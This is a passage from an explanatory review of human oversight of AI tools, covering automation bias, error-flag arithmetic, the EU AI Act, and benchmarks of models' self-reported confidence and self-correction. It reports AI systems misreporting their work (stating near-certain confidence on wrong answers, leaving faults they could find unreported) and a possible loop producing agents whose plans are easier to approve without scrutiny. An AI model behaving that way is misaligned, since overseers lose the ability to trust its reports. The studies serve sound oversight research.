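These signals can have innocent explanations. An officer whose reviews fall from six minutes to two may have become more skilled, and one who overrides the tool less often may be using an improved version. Spending no extra time on complicated applications is more suspicious, because skill alone seems unlikely to make them as quick to review as simple ones.

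Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, test the officer more directly. A manager puts known mistakes into the tool's output and counts how many the officer catches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that misses could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The threshold would have to be set carefully, because each officer would see few planted errors. With five a month, an officer who catches 80% of them on average would miss two or more in about a quarter of months. The office would also have to make sure that no planted error affected a real applicant's payments.

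Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its operator tires. Developers often use approval as a training signal. If tired operators approve whatever reads fluently, training could produce agents whose plans are even easier to approve without thought. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility and reports no experiment of its own.

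The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference is real, but their evidence that abilities are already declining is thin. It is mostly people's accounts of their own difficulties and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. Neither measures how well people supervise agents.

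Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls on public agencies to monitor over-reliance after they deploy a system. In his research, systems designed for quick, direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. An agency that tested its officers only in the first week could therefore miss the problem.

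The idea of showing officials their own past decisions predates current AI. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a 2012 article on American courts by Kang and colleagues, which suggested recording decisions to build a track record that might reveal bias. The article addressed implicit bias, such as racial or gender bias, rather than deference to a machine.

The benefits office could use such a record to look for similar cases that an officer had treated differently. Suppose an officer reversed 9 of 30 recommended refusals for applicants from one district and 3 of 30 for applicants from another. The officer would probably never notice the gap, though one of that size could arise by chance. Even a gap too large to be explained by chance would not show which decisions were mistaken, or whether the applications were alike. The difficulty is greater for judges because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out,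 only another legal procedure can assess the outcome of a legal procedure. A flag could show a judge that two similar cases ended differently, but not which outcome was correct.

Comparing groups may also require data that EU law specially protects, such as ethnicity or disability. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), organisations that use AI systems may now process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

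### What the EU AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, mentions automation bias by name. Its Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output.

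Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly. It does not specifically require any of the flags in the table. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will try to satisfy the words about awareness with a paragraph in the manual. They argue that a notice is not enough because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, so providers should take measures that reduce the bias. Skitka's experiments partly support them, since her "Verify" prompt failed but training reduced commission errors.

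Responsibility is also divided awkwardly between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 14 places the duty about awareness on the provider, but the bias occurs in the benefits office, where managers control workload and training. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading the two articles together, so that deployers must also address the causes they control. Their reading is plausible, but no court has tested it yet.

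Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is long enough to compare errors from month to month, but too short to reveal a habit that develops over years. Logs could also be used as evidence in court. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias and that courts will probably depend on experts, who could check time stamps for signs of inattention.

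Such evidence may matter under data protection law too. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on a machine's output, even when an employee has the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can still count as automated when the AI Act's oversight rules have been followed. A log of officers confirming every refusal within seconds could help an applicant argue that the tool had made the decision.

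Some tools may be exempt from the oversight rules. One exception covers systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review, and providers judge for themselves whether it applies. A provider might claim it for a disagreement flag that only checks decisions officers have already made. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can give a "supporting" tool more influence than its provider intended.

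As of October 2026, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for eligibility tools on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They will now apply to eligibility tools from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. A tool in use before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, except that public authorities must make even unchanged tools comply by 2 August 2030.

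### Objections of principle

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that recording how long each officer spends on each file is workplace surveillance, and they warn that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Officers who know that quick approvals trigger an alert can leave a file open without reading it. They can also overrule a few recommendations to look independent, which harms applicants whose recommendations were correct.

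An office could reduce the threat to staff by showing each officer's patterns only to that officer and giving managers totals for the whole office. But an officer who has stopped paying attention may ignore that alert as well. Planted errors are harder to game than review times because the officer has to find the error, though staff may learn what planted errors look like.

The law requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and Mondaq lists employee monitoring and performance evaluation among the high-risk uses. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) states that emotion recognition at work is already unlawful, with limited exceptions, so a monitor that inferred frustration from an officer's face would be legally doubtful. A manager who receives alerts from an AI monitor also becomes the operator of a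 second system, and may trust its assessments of the officers too readily.

Flags can also shift blame. After a wrongful refusal, the provider can point to the warning, and the manager can point to the officer who ignored it. Spatola describes officials who remain formally responsible but rely heavily on a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier identify an incentive that could make this worse. Providers may flag doubts about their outputs freely to comply with Article 14, because the harm falls on the deployer and the people affected when operators reject correct outputs. If the tool marked half of its recommendations as doubtful, each officer would have 50 warnings a month and little time to investigate them.

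The same records can show that the officer was not at fault. If all 20 officers miss more planted errors at the end of the month, workload is a more likely explanation than individual carelessness. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and to reward good oversight. The records would protect officers only if the officers and their representatives had access to them.

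A system that checks its own output may miss an error because the same flaw affects both the output and the check. For example, a tool trained on records that understate self-employed people's incomes could be wrong about those people and still report high confidence. Flags about operators have a similar weakness when operators are judged against the tool's answers, because an officer who often corrects the tool's mistakes will look unreliable.

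The main reply is to use checks that don't depend on the tool's judgement, such as raw logs, planted errors and samples that people reassess without seeing its output. Mitchell and colleagues also mention "guardian agents", which would monitor the interaction between operator and agent and alert the operator to problems. A guardian built on the same model as the tool might share its blind spots. Imperfect flags can still be useful, though. If an officer has time to recheck ten files a month, the tool's flags help when the ten files it marks contain more errors than ten chosen at random.

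## When a warning reduces errors: a calculation

A flag can mark a large share of a system's errors and still leave the operator with more mistakes than before. The outcome depends on how the operator handles the flagged outputs and how much less carefully they read the rest.

The calculation uses terms from signal detection theory, a framework from perception research that describes how well a detector picks out a signal from background noise. Here the signal is a wrong output. A flag's hit rate is the share of wrong outputs it marks, its false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it marks, and its precision is the share of marked outputs that are wrong.

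A high hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that oversee AI recommendations, illustrates the two rates with an overseer that rejects 99% of wrong recommendations and 58% of correct ones. Given 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, it would catch 99 errors and reject 522 correct recommendations. The study also checks whether the overseer identified the actual fault when it rejected an error, since an overseer that rejects everything will sometimes be right by accident.

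The theory separates a detector's sensitivity from its threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the detector tells wrong outputs from correct ones:

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A detector that does no better than chance has a d′ of 0. A flag that marks 70% of errors and 10% of correct outputs has a d′ of 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.8. The threshold is the amount of suspicion needed to trigger a flag. Lowering it produces more hits but also more false alarms, a trade-off that Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, studied with a system that looked for military targets alongside a drone operator.

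*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to the overseer, who has to pick out inaccurate or unfair outputs. The overseer is then one detector, and a flag from the machine adds a second. The person and the machine can differ in both sensitivity and threshold, as they do in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018).

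### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of which are wrong. (The figures in this example are invented.) Without flags, the operator catches 40 of the errors and misses the other 60. For simplicity, assume the operator never overturns a correct recommendation unless it is flagged.

Now the system flags 70% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the correct ones. The operator reads the flagged recommendations closely and catches 80% of the wrong ones, but also overturns 10% of the correct ones. The operator glances at the unflagged recommendations and catches only 10% of the wrong ones.

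| Recommendation | Number | What the operator does | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, flagged | 70 | corrects 56 | 14 |
| Wrong, unflagged | 30 | corrects 3 | 27 |
| Correct, flagged | 90 | overturns 9 | 9 |
| Correct, unflagged | 810 | overturns none | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **50** |

The flag reduces total errors from 60 to 50. The operator misses 41 of the system's errors instead of 60, but also reverses nine correct outputs, which cancels nearly half of that gain.

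How good does the flag have to be? Let *h* be its hit rate, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares of errors that the operator catches without flags (0.4), among flagged outputs (0.8) and among unflagged outputs (0.1). With the flag, the operator catches *hb* + (1 − *h*)*c* of all errors. This is more than *a* only if

*h* > (*a* − *c*) / (*b* − *c*) = 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%.

To count false alarms as well, let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *f* the false-alarm rate and *r* the share of flagged correct outputs that the operator overturns. The condition becomes

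*h* > [*a* − *c* + *fr*(1 − *p*)/*p*] / (*b* − *c*) = 0.39 / 0.7, or about 56%.

A flag with a hit rate of 40% would leave 71 errors uncaught, 11 more than with no flag. The operator would still catch most of the 40 flagged errors but would miss 54 of the 60 unflagged ones, because they would take the absence of a flag as a guarantee that the output was correct. If the operator still caught 40% of the unflagged errors, the only break-even point would come from false alarms.

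An operator can reasonably relax somewhat when a recommendation is unflagged. With the original flag, 30 of the 840 unflagged recommendations (3.6%) are wrong, compared with 10% of the whole set. Relaxing becomes a problem when the operator assumes that no unflagged recommendation is wrong.

Operators may not notice when a poor flag is hurting their performance, or stop using it. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect ...*, people rely less on a diagnostic aid as it becomes less reliable, but they may keep depending on it below a reliability of about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. That figure comes from aids that look for events themselves, so it isn't a break-even point for flags on AI outputs.

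The designer can also move the threshold. The next table shows three threshold settings for a flag with the same d′ of 1.8, assuming that the operator responds to flags the same way at each setting.

| Setting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Outputs flagged | Precision | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 2% | 58 | 69% | 64 |
| Middle | 70% | 10% | 160 | 44% | 50 |
| Lenient | 90% | 30% | 360 | 25% | 54 |

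The strict setting has the worst result despite having the best precision, so a developer who tuned the flag to keep false alarms rare would do harm in this example. The lenient setting would probably do worse than the table shows, because an operator with 360 flags to check has less time for each.

The example is biased against flags because it assumes that operators accept every correct output that isn't flagged. Real operators overturn some correct outputs without prompting, as the clinicians studied by Choudhury and colleagues did with 16.5% of correct recommendations. If flags made operators less suspicious of unflagged outputs, they would prevent some wrongful reversals as well as cause some.

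### The same flag on a more reliable system

Suppose the developer improves the system until it is wrong in 1% of cases, and keeps the same flag. Of 1,000 recommendations, ten are now wrong, and the flag marks seven of them along with 99 of the 990 correct ones. Its precision drops from 44% to under 7%, although its hit rate and false-alarm rate have not changed. When errors are rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false flags than true ones, which is known as the base-rate effect.

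If the operator behaves as before, the flag now raises the number of errors from six to about 14, because the operator misses about four of the system's errors and wrongly overturns about ten correct recommendations. No hit rate would be high enough to prevent this increase, since the formula now gives a required rate of 184%. With these response rates, the flag no longer reduces errors once the system errs in fewer than 5% of cases.

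An operator who learns that 14 in 15 flags are false will presumably overturn fewer correct outputs, but will probably also take the true flags less seriously. The count also treats every mistake as equally bad. At a 1% error rate, the flag prevents 1.9 missed errors but causes 9.9 wrongful reversals, which is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about five times the harm of a wrongful reversal. That may well be true in cancer screening, but it is much less clear in a benefits office, where a reversal could stop somebody's rent money.

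### Errors that differ, and a way to check

The benefit of a flag depends on which errors it marks as well as on its hit rate, because the operator may have found some of them anyway. Suppose the operator catches 40 of the 100 errors without help. The flag also marks 40, and the operator corrects all of these while checking everything else as carefully as before. If the flag marks the same 40 errors that the operator would have caught, 60 remain, just as they would without the flag. If it marks 40 of the 60 that the operator would have missed, 20 remain.

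Errors often overlap. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The study used them to simulate a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided with the AI 53% of the time. This suggests that the cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too.

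The procedure still beat the usual practice of showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. The AI was right in 77% of cases, and the second person sided with it in 71% of the disagreements in which it was right. In effect, a disagreement between two independent judgements served as the flag, and the second person acted on it. This required a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

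People who received the advice directly had trouble telling when it was good. When the AI contradicted their first answer, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. Berger and colleagues define these as the hit rate and false-alarm rate for accepting advice, and the averages imply a d′ of only about 0.4.

A flag does not remove this difficulty, because the operator still has to decide which flags to believe. Suppose the operator in the example has no way to check and overturns all 160 flagged recommendations. This corrects 70 errors and creates 90, leaving 120, compared with 100 if the operator had accepted everything unread. For yes-or-no decisions, overturning every flagged recommendation increases the total number of errors whenever the flag's precision is below 50%. Such a flag can still show which recommendations are worth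 checking, but the operator has to check them.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes asking whether the cues that would reveal a problem are accessible, observable and timely for the person on duty, and whether that person can detect them. A radiologist can re-examine the marked part of a scan, but a benefits officer who cannot see the applicant's bank records can only guess whether a flagged refusal is wrong.

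### Measuring the operator's response

The result of the invented example depends on the operator's catch rates, which a designer seldom knows and has to guess. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) replace such guesses with a measurement in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Their framework (described here from the August 2026 version) covers decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true or false.

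The calculation needs two quantities. *F* is the distribution of the AI's assessments, meaning how often it rates a statement 50% likely to be true, how often 90%, and so on. *V*(*x*) is the share of cases that people classify correctly after seeing an assessment of *x*. The assessments have to be calibrated, so that 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true are true. A developer can calibrate the raw scores using past cases with known answers.

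An AI that picks the likelier answer on its own is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer compares this with *V*(*x*), lets the AI decide the cases where it does better, and gives the rest to people. The designer then weights the results by *F* to predict overall accuracy.

In this framework, *V* includes the effect of reduced effort. If people stop checking when they see an assessment of 95%, *V*(0.95) will be lower than it could have been. The designer does not need to know whether laziness, trust or bad reasoning lowered it.

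This works only if *V* stays the same when the designer changes the policy, for example by showing people a rough category instead of an exact number. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail when people and the AI rely on the same evidence. In their experiment, the correlation between people's and the AI's assessments was low, at 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones.

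The experiment took place on Prolific in two stages. In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for every correct answer. They were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o alone (73.3%).

That near-tie results from two opposite differences. When GPT-4o's assessment was 50%, no better than a coin flip, people were right 62% of the time. When it was confident, they did worse than if they had copied it. At an assessment of 81%, for example, they were right about 79% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues call this under-response, because people gave the AI's assessment too little weight. This is the opposite of automation bias, and a flag that made these participants more suspicious of confident assessments would have lowered their accuracy.

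People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated certain to be true than on one it rated 50% likely to be true. This made their own information noticeably worse only for statements that the AI rated as probably false.

Participants' overconfidence did more harm than their distrust of the AI. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting participants' overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added 0.1. They did not preregister this analysis, and an earlier study of professional radiologists by Agarwal and others found that distrust of the AI was the problem instead. The paper suggests that professionals may know their own abilities better than amateurs do. *Benchmarking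 Automation-Aided Signal Detection* also found that people made poor use of a good aid. Even when the aid had a d′ of 3, participants performed almost as badly as the least efficient models of how to combine two opinions.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that exaggerating a confident AI's confidence, to compensate for people underweighting it, would slightly reduce accuracy once people learned to discount the exaggeration. Predicted accuracy would then be 73.3%, compared with 73.5% when the AI's confidence is reported without exaggeration.

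Using the first stage's results, they calculated that the AI should decide alone when its assessment was below 33% or above 69%, and that people should decide the cases in between. In September 2024, they tested five policies on 2,000 new participants.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No assessment of the individual statement | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | The exact assessment | 72.3% |
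| People decide everything | One of three levels, like a traffic light | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No assessment of the individual statement | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The exact assessment | 74.9% |

All five results fell within about 1.6 points of the predictions from the first stage, which is good evidence that the method works for this task. When people had to decide every case, the AI's assessments helped, and showing them as three levels was as useful as showing exact numbers. When the AI could decide some cases, almost all of the score's value came from using it to choose which cases went to people. Telling people how uncertain the AI was about the cases they received added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

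Agarwal and colleagues then consider a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements correctly. The best division would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but it would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's assessments, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions are based on the 2024 participants' behaviour, and people who knew they had a much better model might defer to it more. The ground truth is also imperfect. When Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of Sol's supposed errors, they attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels.

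The same comparison applies to the operator with 1,000 recommendations. The operator catches three errors among the 840 unflagged ones. Reviewing only the 160 flagged recommendations would therefore leave 53 errors instead of 50 and save 84% of the reading. An employer might accept that trade-off for checking product descriptions. For benefit refusals, nobody would review 840 decisions, including any with errors the flag was not designed to detect.

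## Tests of whether AI systems detect and report their own errors

The invented example in the previous section assumed a flag that marks 70% of errors. A language model that flags its own errors may mark fewer because it has no sign that an answer is doubtful, cannot find the fault, or does not report a fault it could find.

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) treats knowing about an error, finding it, admitting it and correcting it as distinct abilities. Suppose the model behind the benefits tool enters an applicant's income from last year by mistake. It might give the file a low confidence score without linking the score to the income. Or it might submit the form without comment, then correctly identify the old figure when an officer asks. An officer can correct the error, but needs some signal to know where to look.

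### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask it for a percentage along with its answer. This can be done with any model, including commercial ones whose developers keep the internals secret.

A developer with more access can ignore what the model writes about its confidence and look at how it produced the answer. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing one. When the probability is spread over many tokens, the model is less certain how to continue, so the size of the spread, called entropy, can serve as a measure of doubt. The developer can also train a probe, a small classifier that learns from questions with known answers which of the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes while processing text) tend to accompany mistakes. Repeated sampling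 needs no access to the internals. The developer asks the model the same question, for example, ten times and counts how often the answers agree, which takes ten times as much computation.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared these sources on 1,000 trivia questions using Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small model with about four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

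| Source of the score | What it requires | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage stated by the model | One answer | 0.554 |
| Entropy of the first token | One answer, plus the token probabilities | 0.701 |
| Probe on hidden states | One answer, access to the internals, and training questions with known answers | 0.805 |
| Ten repeated answers | Ten answers and, as measured here, an answer key | 0.999 |

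The model's stated confidence percentages were almost useless for identifying its errors. It gave near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers, although only 57.2% of them were right. The probe of its hidden states separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, so those states contained information about correctness that the percentages lacked.

The 0.999 is not a realistic target for a flag, because Cacioli counted how many of the ten answers were correct, which requires knowing the correct answer. An operator could only count how many answers agree, and a model that makes the same mistake ten times would look certain.

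Cacioli then used the ten-answer counts to train the model to state better percentages. The planned version lowered the AUROC to 0.509. It left out the questions the model usually got wrong, so almost every training example showed high confidence. A second attempt included those questions and raised the AUROC to 0.774. The model now stated either 5% or 95% nearly every time, so its percentages worked as a flag for likely errors. According to the published figures, it gave a 5% rating to about 77% of its wrong answers and 22% of its right ones.

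The model flags its errors respectably for such a small model, but the training also reduced its accuracy on trivia questions from 57.2% to 49.7%. Cacioli designed the second attempt after seeing the first one fail, so the result needs independent replication.

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out long chains of reasoning. They scored how decisive each step sounded and compared it with three internal estimates of the model's confidence. Across seven models, the wording matched the estimates poorly, and training a model to reason did not improve the match. Prompts that had helped ordinary models express doubt mostly failed with reasoning models.

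The internal estimates also differed from each other. The reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 87% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems and 11% of a set of very hard expert questions. Between the two sets, the estimate that used hidden states fell only from 0.89 to 0.82, while the one that used token probabilities fell from 0.80 to 0.61. These estimates average the confidence of individual steps and do not directly predict whether the final answer is right. A developer who used the hidden-state estimate to predict that would see little sign of the drop in accuracy.

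### Knowing that an answer may be wrong

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that stated 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC, although an operator who took the 98% literally would be badly misled. The Brier score also takes account of the size of the numbers. It is the average of

(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability of being right and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For an answer given with 90% confidence:

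- if it is right, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01;
- if it is wrong, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

Overstating confidence worsens a model's score under this rule. A model that is right 60% of the time receives an average penalty of 0.24 if it states 60% confidence and 0.33 if it states 90%.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, used the Brier score to test 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have learned them in training. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times and gave its confidence each time.

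Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best (lowest) score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better than older ones. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

The volunteer and the best models scored nearly the same, but the volunteer's confidence did much more than Gemini 3.1 Pro's to separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly and would have scored 0.208 by the same method. Gemini therefore got its good score partly by making fewer mistakes. One volunteer is too few to say anything about people in general.

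Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence each time. Even a perfectly calibrated model can score worse than this. If it was right half the time and always stated 50%, it would score 0.25. Flash-Lite's 0.367 is still bad, because any model can score 0.25 by stating 50% for every answer.

Confidence may be less reliable on harder work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model then estimated its chance of success on each one before attempting them. The researchers removed 13 conjectures, some because mathematicians or the model had already solved them and others because the wording was faulty,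 which left 87.

The model's average estimate for these was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, again worse than it would have scored by stating 50% for everything.

| Estimated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

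The model's estimates still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. A mathematician who pursued only the 17 problems that the model rated at 75% or higher would have obtained four of the nine solutions with a fifth of the work. But with only nine successes, the AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. Several of the solved problems were also closely related, so there were fewer than nine independent successes.

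The way Khaitan and colleagues chose the problems probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence. If a model makes errors in both directions when it judges difficulty, a list of the problems it considers easiest will contain many whose difficulty it has underestimated. The study also had no problems rated below 50%. A forecast made before starting work also differs from a judgement about a finished answer. After the attempts, the records listed only partial progress on 75 of the original 100 problems, so the poor forecasts did not lead to dozens of false proofs. This was partly because a separate copy of the model had to check every claimed solution before the researchers accepted it.

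In another audit, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models 41 questions about a synthetic folder of financial and insurance documents, and asked how confident they were in their finished answers. (This is Luis Sánchez of Toryx, not the author of the review of AI and clinical reasoning.) Each model attempted every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the whole folder. The table shows the answers in which two of the models reported at least 90% confidence.

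| Model | Documents | Answers given with 90–100% confidence | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant only | 123 of 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Whole folder | 118 of 123 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | Relevant only | 97 of 123 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | Whole folder | 81 of 118 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Fable 5 was close to calibrated when given the relevant documents and somewhat overconfident when given the whole folder.

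Suppose the system flagged every answer below 90% confidence when the model had the whole folder. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this would flag four of the 26 wrong answers and one of the 97 right ones. For Fable 5, it would flag 14 of the 23 wrong answers and 23 of the 95 right ones, a hit rate of 61% and a false-alarm rate of 24%. The hypothetical operator from the previous section would need a hit rate of about 57% to benefit from such a flag, so Fable 5's flag would be barely worth having.

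Sánchez gives good reasons not to rely on the exact figures. The grading program marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Across the six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of at least 80%. Under a provisional regrading, that share fell to about half. Two of the 41 questions were also defective. Some of the apparent overconfidence therefore came from grading errors, but many confident wrong answers remained under every scoring Sánchez tried.

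No model declined to answer, but the required format did not include an option to decline. A system designed to pass doubtful cases to an officer might do better.

### Finding the fault

A low score indicates a possible error but doesn't show the operator what it is. That requires a model that can examine its own work and locate the error.

A model that leaves its own mistake uncorrected may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or may have the knowledge and not apply it. To separate these explanations, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested the same error both in the user's message and at the start of the model's answer, as if the model had just written it. For example, if a model's reply to a question about 1 + 1 begins with "The answer is 3", the model may stop there, although it would correct a user who wrote the same thing.

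Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in its own answer) / (share corrected in the user's message).

If a model corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 28 of 100 in its own answer, its correction rate is 65% lower for its own answer. This relative drop, called the blind spot, averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without special training in reasoning. The blind spot appeared in trivial sums as well as in multi-step mathematics, so difficulty alone cannot explain it.

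Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The example answers that developers use to train ordinary chatbots rarely contain corrections, whereas text from reasoning models is full of words like "Wait" and "However". Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and training one small model on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

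Tsui planted the errors, and many were easy to see, so these results do not mean that models could catch most of their own errors with a little prompting. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of mistakes they had really made when these were presented as someone else's. They had the knowledge to catch at least that share, and a different prompt might have revealed more. But if the benefits tool performed similarly, this kind of second look would miss about nine in ten of its errors.

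The result for "Wait" also calls for caution because every answer in the benchmark contained an error, so a model could only gain by reconsidering. The experiment could not measure how often the same prompt would make a model abandon a correct answer, which an operator would experience as a false alarm.

If models are better at finding errors in other people's text than in their own, a developer could copy a model's finished work into a new session and ask for a review. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tried this with 30 pieces of work generated by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. The same model reviewed them under four conditions, and Song matched the errors it reported with the planted ones.

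| Type of review | Planted errors found | Reported faults that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| New session, with the original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

A review in a new session did better than a second review in the original session. It was not clearly better than a single review in the original session, which found slightly more errors but also reported more faults that matched no known error. In the first version of the paper, Song claimed an advantage over both. In the second version, Song withdrew part of that claim after excluding one set of results whose origin could not be verified. The other records also lack the model's raw output, so the remaining result still needs confirmation.

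It is perhaps surprising that the new session helped so little, given the blind spot Tsui described. This may be because a direct request for a review already makes the model reconsider its text, as "Wait" does.

The figures are low in every row, which matters more to an operator than the differences between them. The best reviews missed more than 70% of the planted errors. About 70% of the faults reported in a new session matched no planted error. Some of these may have been real faults that Song did not plant, but an operator would still have to investigate them all.

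A developer might try to improve a model's checking by giving it evidence from another program. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how well models judge such evidence. They asked models to look for security flaws in code, with notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true, while others wrongly reported a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing. The study covered 916 pairs of flawed and repaired functions and 11 model configurations.

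False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy. The model often found the check that a false warning described as missing, but a false assurance gave it no reason to look. The missed flaws resemble the omission errors of Skitka's students, who missed events when their monitoring aid did not alert them.

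Telling the models to treat assurances as unproven claims seemed to help at first, but the improvement disappeared on new code. Having the model check each note in a separate step, then showing it which notes had failed, worked better. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, while a second model's gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

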